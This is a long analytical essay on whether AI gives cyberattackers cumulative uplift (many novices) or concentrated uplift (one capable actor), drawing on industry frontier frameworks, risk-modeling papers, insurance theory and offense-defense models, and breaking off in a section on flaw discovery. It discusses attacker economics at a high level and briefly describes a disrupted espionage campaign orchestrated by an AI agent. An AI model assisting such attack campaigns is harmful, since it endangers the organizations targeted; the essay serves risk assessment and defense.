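# Cumulative and concentrated uplift: whether AI in the hands of many novice attackers could break the attacker-defender balance in cyber operations

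## What uplift means and where the question comes from

"Uplift" is the help that artificial intelligence can give to people who attack computer systems. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 13, 2026) describes two kinds. Uplift may be cumulative, "enabling a population of novice attackers that may break the attacker-defender balance", or it may add to "a single actor's ability to achieve a large scale attack". The report gives the subject one sentence, which lists how to distinguish the two kinds among the "open questions".

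Cumulative harm might come from ten thousand people who each steal a little more than they could have before, and concentrated harm from a single group that shuts down a region's power supply. A test or safeguard designed for one may miss the other entirely.

The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit founded in 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund it through fees, their representatives sit on its operating board, and it does not lobby. The report covers the policies of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It grew out of discussions among experts from the member firms, and it aims to record where those firms agree on which cyber capabilities should worry them, how to test for these capabilities, and what to do when a model has them. The report is therefore good evidence of what the companies think they have not worked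 out, though it is not an independent audit.

They do not seem to have worked out the definition since. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists five issue briefs between the report and the end of July 2026, and judging by their titles, none addresses it. Meanwhile, the companies' concern about cyberattacks has become very public. *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* (Washenko, 2026) reported in August that the signatories were calling for collective action on cyber defense.

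### How an attack proceeds

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps, called a kill chain. The attacker learns about the target, assembles tools and then gains a foothold, perhaps with a stolen password. The attacker then widens that access and moves from machine to machine, trying to avoid detection, until they can reach the system they are after. The main damage comes last, when the attacker copies data, locks files or stops machinery. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalog of attackers' methods, divides this process into 14 "tactics", from reconnaissance to impact.

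Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built a set of risk models on this catalog in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In their models, an attack succeeds only if the attacker succeeds at every modeled step. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real attackers repeat steps, reorder them and sometimes partly succeed. But it shows why help with one step can matter so much. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the first four and a 10% chance at the fifth. The chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 6.6%. If an AI system raises the chance at the fifth step from 10% to 50%, the overall chance rises to about 33%. If it instead makes one of the easy steps certain, the overall chance rises only to about 7.3%.

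For this reason the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for the bottlenecks in an attack and ask whether a model removes them. Novices and experts get stuck at different points, so a model that greatly helps one group might barely help the other.

Many attacks exploit a flaw in software. If the flaw is known, the software's maker has usually published a fix (a patch), and the attack works only on people who have not installed it. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix because the maker does not yet know about it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to deal with the flaw. A diligent defender can patch known flaws but must rely on other layers of protection against zero-days. Nearly every company in the Frontier Model Forum's survey treats the discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign.

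A hardened target is a system whose owners have installed every available patch, watch for intrusions, and follow current good practice in configuring it. This definition is imprecise. The Forum found limited agreement on what counts as "best practice" in security, and the standard changes because defenders adopt new tools too. Hardened targets can still be breached. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect AI models from theft, listed several organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, including Google, Microsoft and US intelligence agencies.

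### The range of attackers

The same RAND study introduced a scale of attackers' "operational capacity", with five classes from OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an upper limit on the people, time and money an attacker brings to an operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions in full.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical operations |
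|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
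| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The budget grows a millionfold from the bottom of the scale to the top. Phishing emails, which trick employees into giving up a password or paying a false invoice, are a familiar case at the low end, and Murray and colleagues use phishing as their OC1 scenario. The best-known case toward the high end is the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program with the computer worm Stuxnet. RAND includes the Iranian program among its examples of well-defended organizations that attackers breached, but it doesn't assign the operation a class.

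The scale rates operations, and the same people can run operations of different classes. For example, a skilled gang that sends a crude attack to every address it can find is running an OC1 operation. An OC1 operation therefore doesn't prove that the attacker is a novice, meaning a person with little or no training in offensive security. The classes are also points on a continuum, so an attacker with AI might improve considerably without moving up a class.

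### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with an AI system than without it. Murray and colleagues distinguish efficacy uplift (a better chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better-defended victims). An attacker could gain a lot of one kind of uplift and none of the others.

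Most of the difficulty in measuring uplift comes from choosing the baseline, which is the tools and knowledge an attacker would have had anyway. The size of the uplift depends on that choice. In a hypothetical training exercise, 100 novices try to break into a practice network. Working from memory, 5 succeed. With a search engine, 20 do. With an AI model that anyone can download for free, 35 do, and with a company's new model, 40. The new model's uplift is 35 percentage points against unaided novices, 20 against novices with a search engine, and 5 against novices with the free model.

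Researchers measure uplift against different baselines. In the controlled trials that the Frontier Model Forum describes, one group works with AI and another with existing tools, such as search engines. Murray and colleagues use a baseline in which attackers have no AI, or have AI too weak to solve even the easiest of the study's test problems. They built it largely from data on the preceding two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. In their policies, some companies count only what a model adds to everything already public.

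Each of these choices suits a different question. A baseline without AI is useful for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed the threat. A company deciding whether to release a particular model has more reason to ask about marginal risk, the risk that the model adds to what other available models and tools already pose. (Murray and colleagues use "marginal risk" more broadly, for everything that AI adds to their no-AI baseline.) But the narrower measure can miss a large cumulative increase. If ten models come out one after another and each adds 5 points to the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small uplift even though novices end up 50 points better off.

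The choice of baseline also matters for policy. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recommend that regulators require developers to report their models' potential uplift. Without a stated baseline, such reports would be nearly useless for comparing models from different companies.

### Frontier frameworks and their thresholds

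Companies currently make their main commitments on these matters in frontier frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger extra testing or safeguards. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers voluntarily committed to publishing such policies. A developer names a risk, sets a threshold, tests its models against it, and adds safeguards once a model reaches it. Every member of the Forum has such a framework and treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

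The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four types of threshold:

- A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used in training. It is the easiest to measure, but more computation does not always mean more danger.
- A capability threshold is a trigger defined by what a model can do, for example find and exploit a zero-day without human help. Developers can test for this, though it is hard to be sure that the tests measure the abilities that matter most for real attacks.
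- An outcome threshold is a trigger defined by real-world harm that a model could help to cause, such as widespread losses from automated fraud. This ties the policy directly to damage, at the price of having to write realistic scenarios and judge the model's contribution to each.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood or severity of harm itself, for example a maximum expected loss per year. In principle this is what everyone cares about. In practice nobody can estimate it reliably.

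The Forum sees some merit in using compute as a first filter, then comparing the new model with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. Capability thresholds are by far the most common type in cyber, and the Forum defends them as a compromise because capability tracks risk better than compute does and is easier to measure than risk. Murray and colleagues are less satisfied with this compromise, arguing that a company that never measures risk cannot know how far its safeguards reduce that risk, or whether they are enough.

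That objection is especially strong for cumulative uplift, which depends on how many people will use a model to attack others and how often. A laboratory test of what the model can do cannot reveal either number. A risk threshold could take both into account, but companies find this type of threshold the hardest to apply.

### Why the existing consensus leaves the question open

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the company thresholds are worded differently but have converged on two scenarios. One is non-expert uplift, in which a model significantly enables people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is autonomous attack, in which an AI system runs an operation from start to finish without human intervention. The Forum worries about autonomy partly because of scale, since an automated system could work on many targets at once without the fatigue and limited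 attention of human operators.

Non-expert uplift and autonomy do not correspond to cumulative and concentrated uplift. Non-expert uplift describes who receives the help but not how many people receive it. A novice who can now carry out a sophisticated attack might be one of fifty thousand petty extortionists or the one person who disables a hospital network, and both cases fit the threshold equally well. The word "significantly" does not distinguish them either, because the Forum concedes that companies have no agreed meaning for it and must use their own judgment.

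Autonomy describes how much human labor an attack still needs, and it too can lead to either cumulative or concentrated harm. If thousands of people each run a cheap automated tool against small businesses, the harm is cumulative. If one group uses the same tool against a national payment system, it is concentrated. A single operator who launches thousands of small automated attacks at once falls somewhere in between. The thresholds don't specify whether this counts as one large attack or many small ones, because they can trigger safeguards without that distinction. But anyone estimating the harm or deciding which defenses to pay for has to make it.

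The Frontier Model Forum observes that the frameworks also generally do not discuss what highly skilled, well-resourced groups might do with AI, even though these groups may be capable of the greatest harm. It suggests that such groups may gain less from the tools at first and may pay more attention to international norms. Even if that is true, a small proportional gain to a state team with a $10 million budget could matter more than a large one to a hobbyist. A model that saved such a team months of work without running an attack on its own would cross neither of the two common thresholds.

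## Uplift spread over many attackers and uplift held by one

Both kinds of uplift fit into one formula for the harm that attackers cause in an average year:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

An analyst does this calculation for each type of attack, such as phishing or ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), and adds up the results. AI's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it. Murray and colleagues build their cyber risk models from these four factors. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a shorter version that combines attackers and attempts into the number of attempts per year.

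*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) has separate terms for attackers and attempts in its formula because AI could affect them for different reasons. It could give more people an incentive to attack, and it could let existing attackers work faster. Defenders appear in the formula only indirectly, through the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does.

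Cumulative uplift is spread over many attackers, whose individually limited attacks add up. It increases the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, or their chance of success, while the harm per success stays modest. Concentrated uplift increases one attacker's chance of carrying out a single large attack, or the harm it causes.

These definitions are exact only with a threshold for how much harm makes an attack "large". Suppose the threshold is $1 billion. Concentrated uplift is the increase in the probability that one actor's operation causes at least $1 billion of harm, or the increase in the harm when it does. Cumulative uplift is the increase in expected harm from all operations below the threshold, added up over many attackers. An operation is everything that one person or group does as a single effort.

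Any such line is arbitrary. A lone gang that moves from $10 million thefts to $500 million thefts fits neither definition well, and a lower line would make its uplift concentrated. But without some line, two analysts could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about which kind of uplift it provides. One model can also provide both kinds, and the harms then add together.

Both definitions include the chance of success, so testers who find that AI makes an attack more likely to succeed can't tell from that alone which kind of uplift they have found. They also need to know how many people would attempt the attack and how much damage each success would do.

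### Two ways to quadruple the harm

The following figures are invented and small compared with real losses. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs roughly $500 billion a year worldwide.

| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd without AI | 20,000 | 5 | 1% | $100,000 | $100 million |
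| Crowd with AI | 40,000 | 5 | 2% | $100,000 | $400 million |
| Single actor without AI | 1 | 1 | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Single actor with AI | 1 | 1 | 4% | $10 billion | $400 million |

In the crowd, AI doubles both the number of attackers and their chance of success. Doubling either one alone would add $100 million a year, but doubling both adds $300 million because the formula multiplies them.

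The two changes may also be connected, since more people will presumably try an attack that works more often. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that they don't measure this connection. In this example, a researcher who measured only the improved success rate would predict $200 million of harm, half the true figure.

For the single actor, AI changes only the chance of success. Expected harm rises from $100 million to $400 million, the same increase as for the crowd, so no one could tell from these totals whether the uplift was spread over many attackers or held by one.

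The difference shows up in individual years. With AI, the crowd makes 200,000 attempts a year, and on average 4,000 succeed. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, the number of successes stays very close to 4,000. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is the square root of 200,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 63 attacks. That is about $6 million of harm, so the total harm in almost every year is between $380 million and $420 million. A year above $1 billion is practically impossible, because it would require more than 10,000 successes, which is about 96 standard deviations above the average.

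The single actor, by contrast, causes no harm in 96% of years and $10 billion of harm in the other 4%, so the harm in any one year is never close to the $400 million average. Over a decade, the chance of at least one $10 billion attack is about 34% with AI and about 10% without it.

The difference matters for insurance. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* that an insurer covering many similar, independent risks can charge each customer the expected loss plus a safety margin. This would work well for losses caused by the crowd. But an insurer that collected $400 million a year would need 25 years of premiums to pay for one attack by the single actor, and the attack might come in the first year.

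Risk analysts know this weakness of averages well. Fischbeck (2015) points out that multiplying probability by consequence equates a rare event that does great damage with a common one that does modest damage, which can hide what a decision-maker needs to know. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, instead define risk as a set of "triplets", each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes. Either approach would distinguish uplift spread over many attackers from uplift held by one.

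Researchers who model AI risk know this, but they tend to report expected harm because it lets them add up different attacks and compare different models. Anterola and colleagues base their cyber analysis on it. They compare their annual totals with the $1 billion figure in California's AI safety law, while acknowledging that the law's figure refers to a single incident. In the invented example, the crowd could cause $400 million of harm every year without any one attack coming near $1 billion.

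### When the small attacks succeed together

The crowd looks so predictable only because its attacks are independent. Suppose instead that all the attackers sometimes get access to the same new tool, or learn of the same flaw in widely used software. Their chance of success is 1% in 95% of years and 21% in the other 5%. The average is still 2% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21%), so the expected harm is still $400 million.

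An ordinary year now costs $200 million, but one year in twenty costs $4.2 billion because 42,000 of the 200,000 attempts succeed. The chance of a year above $1 billion rises from almost zero to 5%. That is slightly higher than the 4% for the single actor, although the loss is less than half as large as the single actor's. The bad years account for $210 million of the $400 million annual average.

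They would also be easy to overlook. An observer who watched this crowd for ten years would have a 60% chance of seeing only years with $200 million in harm. That observer might reasonably conclude that AI had doubled annual harm from the original $100 million, when on average it had quadrupled it.

How realistic is this version? Awiszus and colleagues distinguish three types of cyber risk according to how losses are connected:

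- Idiosyncratic risks affect one firm independently of others, for example through an internal error.
- Systematic risks come from something that many firms have in common, such as the same software or server.
- Systemic risks spread through connections between firms, as when a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) moves through a network, or when attackers reach many customers through one supplier.

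A crowd of independent attackers poses idiosyncratic risk, but a shared tool or flaw makes the risk systematic. Awiszus and colleagues list several factors that could push many firms' losses up or down together, including newly discovered ways to exploit common software, better security, and better attack tools. They recommend models in which the attack rate varies randomly. The version with good and bad years is a very simple model of this kind. They also cite statistical evidence that the numbers of attacks in different periods are correlated. This supports dropping the assumption of full independence, though it doesn't show that bad years are as frequent or as severe as in the invented example.

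A popular AI model could be one of these common factors. If tens of thousands of attackers relied on the same model, a new version could improve all their chances in the same week. If thousands of them asked it to look for weaknesses in the same product, many could get the same answer. This dependence could also help defenders, because one patch or one change to the model's safeguards could set back all these attackers at once.

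The example also assumes that every successful attack does exactly $100,000 of harm, but real losses vary enormously. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) analyzed monetary losses from cyber events between 2008 and 2020 and found that they generally follow distributions with an infinite mean. Actual losses are always finite, so in practice this means that a few enormous losses dominate the average, and it doesn't stabilize as more data comes in.

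*Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) cites research finding that the chance of a breach exposing more than *n* people's personal details falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*^0.7. Raising *n* tenfold makes such a breach only about five times rarer. If money losses behaved the same way, quadrupling the number of successful attacks would make the largest loss in a typical year about seven times larger, even if the attacks were independent. In a large crowd of attackers, some would cause a very large loss simply by getting lucky with their target.

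This makes any estimate of expected harm less reliable, including estimates for uplift spread over many attackers. Murray and colleagues concede in the methodology paper that their approach probably underestimates total risk when extreme losses are this common. They recommend separately modeling tail risk, the probability of a rare outcome far worse than the average.

### Other ways of dividing uplift

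Researchers use several other terms for how AI helps attackers. Some of them sound like cumulative and concentrated uplift but mean different things.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates capability uplift, which improves attackers' skills so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. It adds a third category for new threats from autonomous systems. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, similarly separates "skill democratization" from increases in scale and speed. It notes that even when AI lowers the expertise an attack requires, the attacker still needs access to the target, a way to check that things work, and operational judgment.

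Murray and colleagues use three terms for their cyber models that correspond more closely to the harm formula: efficacy uplift, volume uplift and target uplift. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the number of attackers times attempts per attacker with AI, divided by the same product without AI. In the invented example, the crowd has efficacy and volume uplifts of 2 each, while the single actor has an efficacy uplift of 4 and a volume uplift of 1.

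Murray and colleagues say there is no simple equation for target uplift, the move to bigger or better-defended victims. This is probably because the attacker switches to a different type of attack, which changes several factors in the harm formula at once. The harm per success goes up, but the chance of success may go down because the new victim has better defenses.

Any of these five kinds of uplift can be cumulative or concentrated, depending on who gets it and what they do with it:

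| Type of uplift | Example with many attackers | Example with one actor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Thousands of novices learn to get past a common defense | One group overcomes the last technical obstacle to disrupting a power grid |
| Throughput | Thousands of fraudsters write phishing emails faster | One team searches a national payment system for flaws in days instead of months |
| Efficacy | Each petty extortionist succeeds twice as often | One planned attack on a port becomes four times as likely to succeed |
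| Volume | More people attempt fraud, or each attempts more of it | One group makes ten attempts on the same large target instead of one |
| Target | Hundreds of gangs move from small firms to medium-sized ones | One gang moves from a small firm to a major bank |

Target uplift comes closest to concentrated uplift, because it often increases the harm from each success. But the harm from the hundreds of gangs in the table would still be cumulative if none of their attacks were large. Volume uplift is also ambiguous, because its value is 2 whether the number of criminals doubles or the existing criminals each make twice as many attempts.

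Evidence about only one of these terms is therefore little help in telling whether uplift is cumulative or concentrated. Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model long since overtaken, on 50 security challenges. It solved 11, including only 1 of the 12 hardest. They judged that AI at that time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. Even if that were still true, the extra speed could go to many fraudsters or to one dangerous team.

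Cumulative uplift can go to professionals as well as novices. For example, uplift is cumulative if AI lets several hundred professional gangs each carry out twice as many thefts. Cumulative uplift is easy to confuse with help for novices because the Frontier Model Forum's description of it mentions "novice attackers".

Companies sometimes combine novices and experts in one threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's definition of "critical" cyber capability, which a model meets if it either gives a low-skilled actor meaningful help with finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities or enables a well-resourced expert to develop and carry out new strategies against hardened targets. The second criterion sounds more like concentrated uplift, but the definition doesn't cover how many experts would benefit or how much harm each might do.

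Trials that compare skill levels also cannot show how many novices would go on to attack someone, even if their results are conclusive. Aguirre and colleagues estimated that AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest of three attack chains by 18 percentage points, though their uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

### Cases that test the definitions

In the invented example, the crowd has many actors who carry out many attacks, each causing a small loss, while the single actor carries out one attack that causes a large loss. Real cases often mix these features, so anyone applying the definitions has to decide whether the number of actors, the number of attacks or the size of each loss matters most.

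The Morris worm shows why the number of attacks is a poor guide to whether uplift is spread out or concentrated. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disrupted thousands of computers. An analyst could count this as one attack or as thousands, but the damage and its cause are the same either way. AI that made such a worm easier to write or more destructive would provide concentrated uplift, because one person ran the operation and the disruption came all at once. The case also shows that the single actor need not be a government or have a large budget. The Frontier Model Forum names the worm, along with the NotPetya malware, as a precedent that companies can study when they plan for catastrophic attacks.

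Uplift can be cumulative even when the model helps only one person. Suppose a ransomware developer uses AI to write software that victims' security tools fail to detect. The developer doesn't attack anyone directly, but rents the software to 500 affiliates, who break into companies and hand over a share of the ransom. None of the affiliates uses AI, but the help reaches all of them through the software. If each of their attacks does limited damage, the uplift is cumulative, although counting only the people who received help from the model would suggest it was concentrated.

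Under this arrangement, the affiliates also have good and bad years together, like the correlated crowd. They all benefit at about the same time when the developer releases a better version, and they all suffer if police arrest the developer. Better software could also provide concentrated uplift, because one affiliate could use it for a single large attack, such as shutting down a national fuel supply.

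A single operator with thousands of AI agents is harder to classify. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Suppose one person directs enough agents to make 200,000 attempts a year, with the same 2% chance of success and $100,000 of harm per success as before. The expected harm is 1 × 200,000 × 2% × $100,000, or $400 million, the same as for the 40,000 people in the original example. Anterola and colleagues' shorter formula, which counts only attempts, would give the same result for the crowd and the lone operator.

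Until recently, the supply of skilled people limited what one operator could do. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity" and argues that most defenses depend on it. In its example, a software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from expert attackers mainly because they spend their time on more valuable targets. If AI sufficiently reduces the effort needed for the hard parts of an attack, these attackers no longer need to be so selective. Irregular is a security firm that tests AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but the economic reasoning is plausible.

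There is also some evidence that coordinating agents can matter more than having an unusual range of skills. Anthropic gave a cyber espionage campaign that it had disrupted in November 2025 its maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk actors. The campaign stood out because the attackers had an AI agent orchestrate it. Because this was espionage, it doesn't show that one person could rob thousands of companies, but it suggests that the lone operator isn't purely hypothetical.

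This operator's thefts are individually small, which suggests cumulative uplift, but they all depend on one person's plan and probably on the same model and infrastructure. If defenders learned to recognize the agents' behavior, nearly all the attempts might fail, and until then a large share might succeed. With ten times as many agents, the same person could cause $4 billion of harm in a year. It would be strange to call that 40,000 petty crimes just because the money came from different victims. If the thefts are part of one coordinated effort, it makes more sense to add up their harm and treat them as one operation. The operator's uplift is then concentrated if the total harm is above the chosen line, and otherwise counts toward the cumulative total.

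The opposite problem arises when many unconnected attackers exploit the same flaw, as in the correlated crowd's bad year, with 42,000 successful attacks and $4.2 billion of harm. To an insurer or a government, such a year might look much like one large attack. The uplift is still cumulative, because nobody planned the overall harm and no individual attacker gained the ability to do more than limited damage. Arresting any one of them would have made almost no difference, whereas arresting the lone operator would stop all of that operator's attacks.

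The best way to distinguish concentrated from cumulative uplift is by whether one operation could cause a large loss without help from unconnected attackers. The number of attacks depends too much on how someone counts them. The number of actors matters for choosing safeguards, since blocking one customer is a very different task from discouraging 40,000, but used alone it would misclassify the ransomware developer.

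Under this test, concentrated uplift always carries a risk of a single large loss, while cumulative uplift may or may not carry a risk of a catastrophic year. An estimate of cumulative uplift should therefore include the chance that a year's losses exceed some stated amount, as well as the expected harm. That chance is much harder to estimate than the expected harm because it depends on how often many attackers would succeed for the same reason. In the invented example, assuming that this happens in one year out of twenty was enough to make a billion-dollar loss more likely from the 40,000 petty criminals than from the one actor capable of a $10 billion attack.

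## What it would mean to break the attacker-defender balance

Cybercrime can increase without breaking the attacker-defender balance. If the number of attackers doubles, but defenders still stop the same share of attacks and repair the damage just as quickly, the harm doubles and nothing else changes. The phrase "break the attacker-defender balance" suggests something worse. The Frontier Model Forum writes that many company frameworks anticipate capabilities that could break the balance in favor of attackers, but it never defines the term.

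The attacker-defender balance is the relation between what attackers can do and what defenders can prevent or repair, each with a given amount of resources. Scholars usually call it the offense-defense balance, a term they borrowed from military studies. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds that scholars tend to think cyberspace favors the attacker but have reached no consensus.

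### Cost, value and losses

The most common definition of the attacker-defender balance compares the two sides' costs. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, quote an example in which a state must invest $3 million to defeat an opponent that invests $1 million in defense, so the balance is 3:1. Similarly, a company that spends $10,000 on security is in a good position if a gang must spend $30,000 to break in, but not if AI cuts the gang's cost to $5,000.

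This definition assumes that the ratio stays the same at every level of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop that assumption. They use a function, F(A, D), for the success an attacker who invests A can expect against a defender who invests D. An analyst can then ask how much the attacker must invest to reach a certain level of success, or how successful the attacker will be if the two sides invest in a fixed proportion. Either answer may change as both sides spend more.

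Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that analysts must count what each side stands to gain as well as its costs. The balance then compares the attacker's benefit minus cost with the defender's benefit minus cost. Slayton's main example is Stuxnet. According to *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a 2017 policy brief based on the article, the operation probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months. The defender did better on cost alone, but both sides valued the program so highly that the perceived benefits greatly exceeded the costs for each of them.

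Slayton concludes that analysts can assess the balance only for specific operations between specific adversaries. The policy brief attributes much of the attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders. If so, there is no single balance between novices and defenders. For example, an extortionist might have an advantage over a dental practice but not over a bank.

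A third approach is to measure how much attackers cost defenders each year, after both sides have adapted. This is close to the expected harm in the formula above, and it is what insurers and governments care about most. But losses can also rise because more business moves online. Counting attacks has a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that observed increases in attack frequency could reflect help from AI or just better detection.

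Annual losses are probably the most useful measure for a large population of novices, since the concern is the total harm they do. Costs and benefits help explain why the losses change.

### Why growth on both sides could favor attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. They call this OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive". They compare it to building a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so a complete wall gives much more than twice the protection of half a wall.

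Their model of cyberattacks applies this idea to the search for zero-days. Suppose a program has 100 undiscovered flaws. An attacker and a defender search independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. As long as neither side's effort exceeds the number of flaws, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

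zero-days = attacker's effort × (number of flaws − defender's effort) / number of flaws

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Zero-days if the attacker's effort stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 90 | 9 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides increase their effort from 10 to 50, the attacker ends up with 25 zero-days instead of 9, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. When both reach 90, the defender has found nearly everything and the attacker has only 9 again. If only the defender increases its effort, the attacker's number of zero-days falls from the start.

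The model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search and that what one side finds doesn't depend on what the other finds. If both sides used similar AI tools, they might find many of the same flaws, which would favor the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automated flaw finding ambiguous. In the long run, they expect defenders to win if their tools can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers create new ones. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, though someone still has to write a patch and every user has to install it.

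Real software still seems to be near the top of the table. Lbath, Suri and colleagues examined a decade of public vulnerability records in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", November 2026), a different survey from the one on critical infrastructure. They cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which suggests that searchers had found only a small part of the existing vulnerabilities.

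AI has not yet exhausted the supply of old, undiscovered flaws. From July to October 2026, finders reported severe flaws at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025. Lbath and colleagues know the age of most flaws in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of flaws elsewhere, so these data cover a small part of all software. If that part is typical, the model implies that improving both sides' tools equally would help attackers for now.

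### When a balance breaks

The attacker-defender balance worsens gradually if each additional attack adds about as much harm as the one before. It breaks if additional attacks also make the existing ones more harmful, because defenders no longer have time to deal with them all. In the harm formula, more attempts then raise the chance of success or the harm per success, so total harm rises much faster than the number of attacks.

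Queueing theory shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose a response team works around the clock and can close 100 security incidents a week. In the simplest model, incidents arrive at random, wait in a single queue, and take a randomly varying time to close. The average time from arrival to closure, in weeks, is then 1 / (100 − arrivals per week).

| Arrivals per week | Average time from arrival to closure | Average number of open incidents |
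|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.4 hours | 4 |
| 95 | 1.4 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 110 | No stable average | Grows by about 10 a week |

Going from 80 to 99 arrivals is an increase of only 24%, but the average incident stays open 20 times as long. If each intruder did damage at a constant rate until the team closed the incident, total damage would be about 25 times greater. Above 100 arrivals, the backlog grows without limit. At 110, it would reach about 520 incidents after a year. If arrivals then fell back to 80, the team could recover, but clearing the backlog would take about six months.

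Real teams use triage, dealing with the most dangerous incidents first, so a long queue of trivial ones may do little harm. They can also automate routine cases, hire help in an emergency, or block thousands of similar attacks with one change. But real attacks often arrive in waves, which can overwhelm a team whose average workload looks manageable. Much of the damage may also happen in the first few hours, in which case even a short delay is harmful.

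Overloaded defenders can get worse at triage, leaving dangerous flaws waiting behind minor ones. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) simulates this in organizations with 260 connected systems, where a growing backlog of flaws also makes intrusions more likely. When flaws were discovered at eight times the normal rate, doubling repair capacity produced a final risk score of 0.66. Segmentation, which limits how easily an intruder can move from one system to another, produced a score of 0.83, and the two together produced 0.62.

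Faghani assumed the model's parameters rather than measuring them in organizations, so these scores don't predict any real organization's risk. The scores also contradict Faghani's claim in the abstract that segmentation can work better than faster repair in networks of this type.

### Four conditions for novices to break the balance

A population of novices could break the balance only if four things were true:

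1. AI makes novices capable of attacks they could not carry out before.
2. Lack of skill is what now limits the number of successful attacks, rather than, say, the difficulty of turning stolen data into money.
3. The additional attacks add up to severe damage.
4. Defenders can't expand their capacity at the same rate.

If novices became capable but still had no way to profit, few would bother to attack. If they attacked but caused only trivial losses, defenders could ignore many of the attacks. And if defenders expanded quickly enough, even a huge increase in attacks might not overload them. In the queue example, if arrivals double from 80 to 160 a week while the team's capacity doubles from 100 to 200, the average time to closure falls from 8.4 hours to 4.2.

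The fourth condition is the easiest to compare with public data, because software flaws are extensively documented. Attackers also use stolen passwords and trick employees, but Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that exploiting software flaws had become the most common way in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, and get people to install it. AI has helped most with finding the flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a competition held by DARPA, a US defense research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%.

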